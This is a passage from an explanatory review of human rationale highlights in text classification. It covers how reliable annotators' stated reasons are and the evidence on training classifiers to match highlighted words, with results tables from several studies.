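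Adding annotators makes a majority mask more likely to omit a reason that only a minority of people would mark. Suppose 20% of people consider a certain word a reason for the label, and annotators are drawn at random from that population. The word has about a 10% chance of entering the majority mask with three annotators but only a 2% chance with nine, because the larger panel more reliably reflects what most people would mark. Its chance of entering a union mask, which includes every word that any annotator marked, rises from 49% to 87%, but the union also collects more mistakes.

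In the example review, the majority vote removes "but", which only annotator C marked. C may have seen it as the word that turns the review from criticism to praise. If a classifier relied on "but", a comparison with the majority mask would count the word as evidence no person would use, even though one of the three annotators did. Researchers could separate such reasons from slips by showing the word to the other annotators and asking whether they accept it. They could also ask C to highlight the text again some weeks later, since people are unlikely to repeat an accidental click.

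### Whether stated reasons are causes

Even a careful annotator may not know which words led to their judgment. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments, and that when asked for a cause, they name one that seems plausible. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

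Another of their studies resembles a highlighting task. They gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, a description of the baby, or both. Neither omission had a detectable effect on the emotional impact that students reported. Yet 86% of those who had read the crib passage said it increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect.

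The CoS-E instructions used by Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues require a similar judgment. Annotators had to mark each word whose removal they thought would make them less confident in their answer. The *Rabbit, Run* students were wrong about this kind of effect, although they were judging how whole passages affected their emotional response.

Agreement between annotators does not show that the words they highlighted influenced their judgments. Nisbett and Wilson report an experiment in which people read a job applicant's file, rated the applicant and said which facts had influenced them. For ratings of intelligence, these reports correlated at 0.94 with the facts' actual effects. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the correlations were between −0.31 and 0.14. Observers who had never seen the file gave nearly the same answers as the readers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Annotators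 could likewise agree on "wonderful" because they share a theory about what makes a review positive, although for a word like this the theory is probably also correct.

People can also give reasons for choices they did not make. In a choice blindness experiment reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. In some trials, the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 such trials, and some gave reasons that referred to features only the other face had.

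Many of those people may have noticed the swap without saying so. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two computer versions of the experiment and asked participants afterwards to identify the swaps. In the first version, 10 of 41 people spoke up at the first swap, but 31 identified it later. This weakens the claim that people do not know what they chose, but it does not show that their reasons are reliable. Eight of the ten people who never spoke up said they had justified pictures they had not chosen.

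When researchers supply the label, as in e-SNLI, annotators highlight words that justify a decision someone else made, so their highlights cannot be a record of how that person reached it.

More recent evidence suggests that people have more insight into their own choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people choose repeatedly between homes or films described by nine attributes, then report how much each attribute had mattered. The average correlation between these reports and the weights inferred from each person's choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. People were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices. But in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, the corresponding correlation averaged only 0.39. In both papers,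 people worked from a short list of attributes, whereas an annotator has to find the influential words in a text.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection by arguing that the questions in the stocking study concerned the causes of a decision process rather than the process itself, and that such causes are not the proper target of introspection. Even if this is right, the defense does not extend to highlights, because a highlighted word would be one of those causes.

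### Justifications that are not causal records

A better defence is that highlights can give good reasons for a label without recording what caused the annotator to choose it. "Acting" and "wonderful" are good reasons to call the example review positive, even if an annotator decided from its overall tone and found the words afterwards. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (2021) classes highlights as evidence and notes that they may be useful as extra supervision or ground truth, even though they do not explain how the evidence leads to the label. Good reasons are enough for a developer who wants to know whether a classifier uses acceptable evidence.

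The defence does not support stronger claims, such as the claim that a classifier with high overlap reasons as people do. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, makes a similar distinction for language models that explain human decisions. A plausible reason counts as a rationale, but a claim about what shaped the decision needs its own evidence, which might come from hiding information and seeing whether the decision changes. Researchers could test highlights the same way by showing new readers the review without "wonderful". If most of them still called it positive, the word would be a good reason for the label but not a necessary one.

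## What happens when models are trained to match the highlights

If highlighted words are good reasons for a label, developers may want their classifiers to rely on them. Several research teams have used the highlights in training to encourage this. Such training often increases the overlap between explanations and human highlights, but overlap can rise without the classifier relying more on the highlighted words.

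### Adding the highlights to the loss

A classifier normally learns by minimising a classification loss, which is large when the correct label gets a low probability. Rationale training adds a second term:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, D(a, r)$$

Here $a$ is the list of token scores, such as attention weights, $r$ is the reference mask, and $D$ measures the distance between them. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the match counts. The classifier needs highlights only during training.

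Attention weights sum to 1, so researchers often rescale the mask to sum to 1 as well. For the example review, the rescaled majority mask gives "acting" and "wonderful" a target of 0.5 each. Suppose the model puts 0.4 of its attention on "wonderful", 0.3 on "but", 0.1 on "acting" and 0.2 on the other words. The mean absolute error is (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2)/9 = 0.11. Training reduces this error by moving attention from "but" to "acting".

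*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* introduced a version called Supervised Rational Attention (SRA). BERT has 144 attention heads, each of which computes its own attention weights. SRA trains one of them to match the highlights of offensive and hateful posts, using squared error as the distance and $\lambda = 10$. The same head supplies the explanation at test time, so the overlap score measures how well it has learned to predict human highlights on new posts. The classifier may still base its decision on other words.

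On HateXplain, SRA had a token F1 of 0.651, compared with 0.497 for ordinary BERT's attention, and accuracy was about the same (0.696 against 0.690). But SRA's AUPRC was slightly lower (0.753 against 0.778), so even training attention directly to match the highlights can improve agreement on one measure and not another.

It also depends on the mask. For *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato and colleagues retrained SRA with several kinds of mask:

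| Training mask | HateXplain, token F1 | HateXplain, AUPRC | HateBRXplain, token F1 | HateBRXplain, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| Union | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| Random tokens | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.535 | 0.694 |
| Soft | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.655 | 0.814 |

The soft mask did best on HateXplain and the majority mask on HateBRXplain, where annotators agreed more. The soft version also used a different loss and soft class labels, so the mask may not be the only cause of the difference. On HateXplain, random tokens gave nearly the same token F1 as the majority mask, which is hard to explain if the score depends on learning from human highlights. Muscato and colleagues used a single random seed, so small differences in the table may be chance.

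### Has the model changed, or only its attention?

A model can match its attention to the highlights and still rely on other words. The top layer's representation of "wonderful" also contains information from the words around it, so the model can put all its top-layer attention on "acting" and "wonderful" and still use "but".

One way to detect this is to explain the trained model with an attribution method that was not used in training. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) did this in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* for a RoBERTa-based model trained on SST. They supervised either top-layer attention or attention rollout, and also scored the models with DecompX, which tracks each token's contribution through the whole network.

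The experiments used two training methods. Joint training minimises the sum of the classification and explanation losses, with settings chosen for classification performance. Constrained training minimises the classification loss while keeping the explanation loss close to the lowest value the model can reach. The table gives AUROC for three attribution methods, where 0.5 is chance, and the classifier's F1 on SST and on Movie Reviews, which it had not trained on. All figures are averages over 15 runs.

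| Training | Attention | Rollout | DecompX | F1, SST | F1, Movie Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.356 | 0.279 | 0.575 | 0.944 | 0.910 |
| Attention, joint | 0.786 | 0.279 | 0.578 | 0.943 | 0.931 |
| Attention, constrained | 0.876 | 0.282 | 0.568 | 0.945 | 0.906 |
| Rollout, joint | 0.370 | 0.287 | 0.574 | 0.941 | 0.927 |
| Rollout, constrained | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.813 | 0.911 | 0.896 |

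Supervising top-layer attention more than doubled its AUROC but left DecompX's almost unchanged. ALTI, which like DecompX tracks the whole network, rose only from 0.590 to 0.645 in the joint version. The simplest explanation is that most of the change was confined to the top layer. A constraint on rollout is harder to satisfy by changing only the top layer, because rollout covers every layer. Constraining rollout raised the AUROC of all the attribution methods, which is good evidence that the model relied more on the words in the mask.

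That model was also a worse classifier, on SST and on every other set of reviews Ferreira and colleagues tried. SST's heuristic mask may be partly responsible. Its words are a poor basis for predicting the label, so a model forced to depend on them would lose useful evidence. More complete highlights might reduce accuracy less.

The results on Movie Reviews also show why better performance on new data is weak evidence that a model uses the highlights. Joint attention training raised F1 by two points, even though DecompX detected no increase in the model's reliance on the highlighted words. Much of the improvement came from fewer bad runs, with the standard deviation falling from 4.4 points to 2.4.

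The hate speech results include a similar comparison with LIME for earlier models that HateXplain trained with and without attention supervision. The table gives their AUPRC, as reported alongside the SRA results. The BiRNN is an older kind of network that processes text in both directions.

| Classifier | Attention, without | Attention, with | LIME, without | LIME, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN | 0.643 | 0.841 | 0.650 | 0.685 |
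| BERT | 0.778 | 0.626 | 0.747 | 0.722 |

For the BiRNN, attention's score rose by 0.198 and LIME's by only 0.035, so little of the gain carried over to a method that training had not targeted. For BERT, both scores fell.

Removal tests are another check, and their results are mixed. If SRA's head pointed to words the classifier depends on, removing them should lower the model's probability more than removing the words ordinary BERT attends to. This drop, called comprehensiveness, was slightly smaller for SRA (0.417 against 0.447), although sufficiency improved from 0.057 to −0.013. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, the result on HateXplain depends on the version of the test. Training with the majority mask gave higher comprehensiveness than training with random tokens (0.417 against 0.380), but lower comprehensiveness in a soft version that disturbs tokens according to their attention weights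 (0.442 against 0.510).

A more direct test would evaluate the model before and after rationale training on the same texts with the human-highlighted words removed. It would not need an attribution method.

### Human highlights against random words

Rationale training might also help for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the highlighted words. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BERT, are you paying attention?* by training attention to match random tokens. For each text, they selected as many tokens as people had highlighted, avoiding the highlighted ones where possible. The table shows their results for BERT trained on all of SST, with KL divergence as the distance. The third column averages F1 over four other sets of review texts.

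| Attention target | F1, SST | F1, other data | AUROC, attention | AUROC, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Human highlights | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Random tokens | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

Training attention on human highlights greatly improved its match with the reference, but SHAP's match fell slightly. On other data, training on random tokens helped as much as training on human highlights. Herrewijnen and colleagues suspect that the extra loss adds noise that keeps the model from memorising its training texts. To test this, they shuffled the labels so that a model could fit them only by memorising. Models without attention targets began to memorise, but models trained with human or random targets did not.

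Spreading attention over the whole text does not seem to explain the gains, since a loss meant to encourage this gave results similar to ordinary training. The evidence is weaker for DeBERTa, a later model than BERT. In one experiment, its scores with this loss are identical to the ordinary model's, and the factor that scales the loss rounds to zero, so the loss may have had no effect.

Human highlights did have an advantage when the training data contained a strong misleading cue. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 film reviews and changed the punctuation in some of them, so that positive reviews had only exclamation marks at the ends of sentences and negative ones only question marks. They then tested the classifiers on unmodified reviews. With the cue in 75% of the training reviews, BERT gave these results:

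| Attention target and distance | F1, unmodified reviews | AUROC, attention | AUROC, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Human highlights, KL divergence | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Random tokens, KL divergence | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Human highlights, squared error | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random tokens, squared error | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The classifier evidently learned more about the words of a review from the human highlights. But the advantage did not appear with every loss. A loss that only required highlighted tokens to rank above the others gave 0.76 with human highlights and 0.77 with random tokens. When the researchers reversed the punctuation cue at test time, F1 was at most 0.01 for every model in the table, so the classifiers still followed the punctuation whenever it was there.

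SHAP's overlap score barely rose, even though the model improved on unmodified reviews. If the explained reviews contained the cue, SHAP may have been right, since the model still relied on it. But AUROC is also insensitive to this kind of change. The reviews average 489 tokens, of which people highlighted 33. Suppose the model stopped using the cue, and 25 punctuation marks dropped from above all the highlighted words in SHAP's ranking to below them. AUROC would rise by only 25/456, or about 0.05. An unchanged overlap score therefore does not prove that the training had no effect.

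SHAP scores can also rise for reasons other than the human highlights. For DeBERTa trained on all of HateXplain, SHAP's AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.75 when the loss discouraged attention to unhighlighted words, but it also rose to 0.74 when random tokens replaced the highlighted words in the loss. This model is an exception, since the researchers generally concluded that attention training hardly changes SHAP explanations. Still, the result shows that a control with random tokens is needed before crediting the human highlights for an improvement, even when the attribution method wasn't used in training.

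### The cost in accuracy and annotation

Models can also train on highlighted passages as separate examples. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* used 87,252 pathology reports, each labelled with the part of the body where a cancer began, and added 96,679 highlighted passages as extra training examples. For comparison, it added the same number of full reports instead.

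| Training data | Accuracy, basic model | Accuracy, stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 0.885 | 0.900 |
| Reports and highlighted passages | 0.888 | 0.904 |
| Reports and more reports | 0.903 | 0.908 |

Adding more reports helped more than adding highlights. But the comparison controls for the number of examples and not the time needed to make them, and the researchers agree that collecting labels and highlights together makes the best use of annotators' time.

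The models could learn little from the highlighted passages that they could not learn from the rest of the reports. Models trained on reports with the highlighted words deleted reached accuracies of 0.881 and 0.900, almost the same as models trained on complete reports. Adding highlighted passages to the training data slightly improved the overlap between attention and human highlights, but adding full reports worked about as well for one of the stronger model's two attention mechanisms. In preliminary experiments, using the highlights as token labels or to guide attention gave lower accuracy than using them as extra training texts.

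In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, Resck, Raimundo and Poco also trained on the highlighted text, but with a loss that compares it with random words from the same text. If $g(s)$ is the classifier's raw score for the correct class when it sees only the words in $s$, the loss is

$$-\ln \frac{e^{g(r)}}{\sum_j e^{g(s_j)}}$$

where $r$ is the human rationale and the sum includes $r$ and, in the main experiments, two random selections. Suppose "acting wonderful" scores 3 for the positive class, while "plot the" scores 1 and "is thin" scores 0. The fraction is 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. If all three selections scored the same, the loss would be 1.10.

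Resck and colleagues trained models with different balances between this loss and the classification loss, then measured how much LIME's explanations overlapped with the human highlights. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between the models they selected and models trained the ordinary way.

| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | DistilBERT | −0.80 | +1.11 |
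| HateXplain | Word frequencies with logistic regression | −9.35 | +6.96 |
| Movie Reviews | DistilBERT | −0.28 | +0.50 |
| Sentiment tweets | DistilBERT | +0.09 | +1.32 |

For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, both the loss and the gain were small. The researchers chose these models using their test results, so the trade-offs probably look better than they would on new data.

They also answer the objection that pursuing plausibility leads to persuasive but false explanations. Their loss doesn't include the explainer, so training cannot teach the model to manipulate LIME's scores directly. Training changes how the classifier decides, and LIME then explains the changed classifier. This is a fair reply if LIME describes that classifier accurately. Sufficiency improved for most of the selected models, while comprehensiveness usually fell slightly. But training on highlighted fragments also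 prepares a classifier for short inputs, which could improve sufficiency even if its explanations were no more faithful.

### Differences between targeted groups

Average overlap can hide differences between posts about different groups of people. Talukdar and colleagues tried to narrow the gap between the highest and lowest AUPRC among eight groups targeted by posts in HateXplain. They added one component to RoBERTa that predicts which tokens people highlighted, and another, an adversary, that predicts the targeted group from the model's internal representation of the post. Training changes the representation to make the adversary's prediction fail.

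With both additions, SHAP's AUPRC rose from 0.48 to 0.52, and the gap between groups fell from 0.05 to 0.02. The gap for Integrated Gradients fell from 0.06 to 0.03. Neither attribution method was part of the loss, so this is better evidence of a change in the model than a rise in supervised attention would be. A separate experiment tested each addition on its own:

| Training | Accuracy | SHAP, AUPRC | SHAP, gap | Int. Gradients, gap |
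|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.748 | 0.47 | 0.049 | 0.058 |
| With rationale loss | 0.756 | 0.50 | 0.043 | 0.052 |
| With adversary | 0.759 | 0.49 | 0.028 | 0.036 |
| With both | 0.763 | 0.52 | 0.020 | 0.030 |

The adversary narrowed the gaps most. It also raised SHAP's overlap by 0.02 without using any highlights, compared with 0.03 for the rationale loss. Part of the improvement in overlap may therefore come from a better classifier overall. A control with random tokens would help show how much.

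The accuracy figures for ordinary RoBERTa conflict, which weakens the comparison. The full method's accuracy of 0.76 appears to be seven points above the baseline in the main results (0.69) but less than two points above the baseline in this experiment (0.75). If the two baselines are different models, differences in ordinary training could also account for some of the change in overlap.

The evidence for a smaller gap is also weaker for SHAP than for Integrated Gradients. Talukdar and colleagues used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether scores differ between groups by more than chance would explain. The SHAP differences were not significant at the 5% level even before the new training ($p = 0.071$). The Integrated Gradients differences were clearly significant before it ($p < 0.0001$) and still just significant afterwards ($p = 0.041$).
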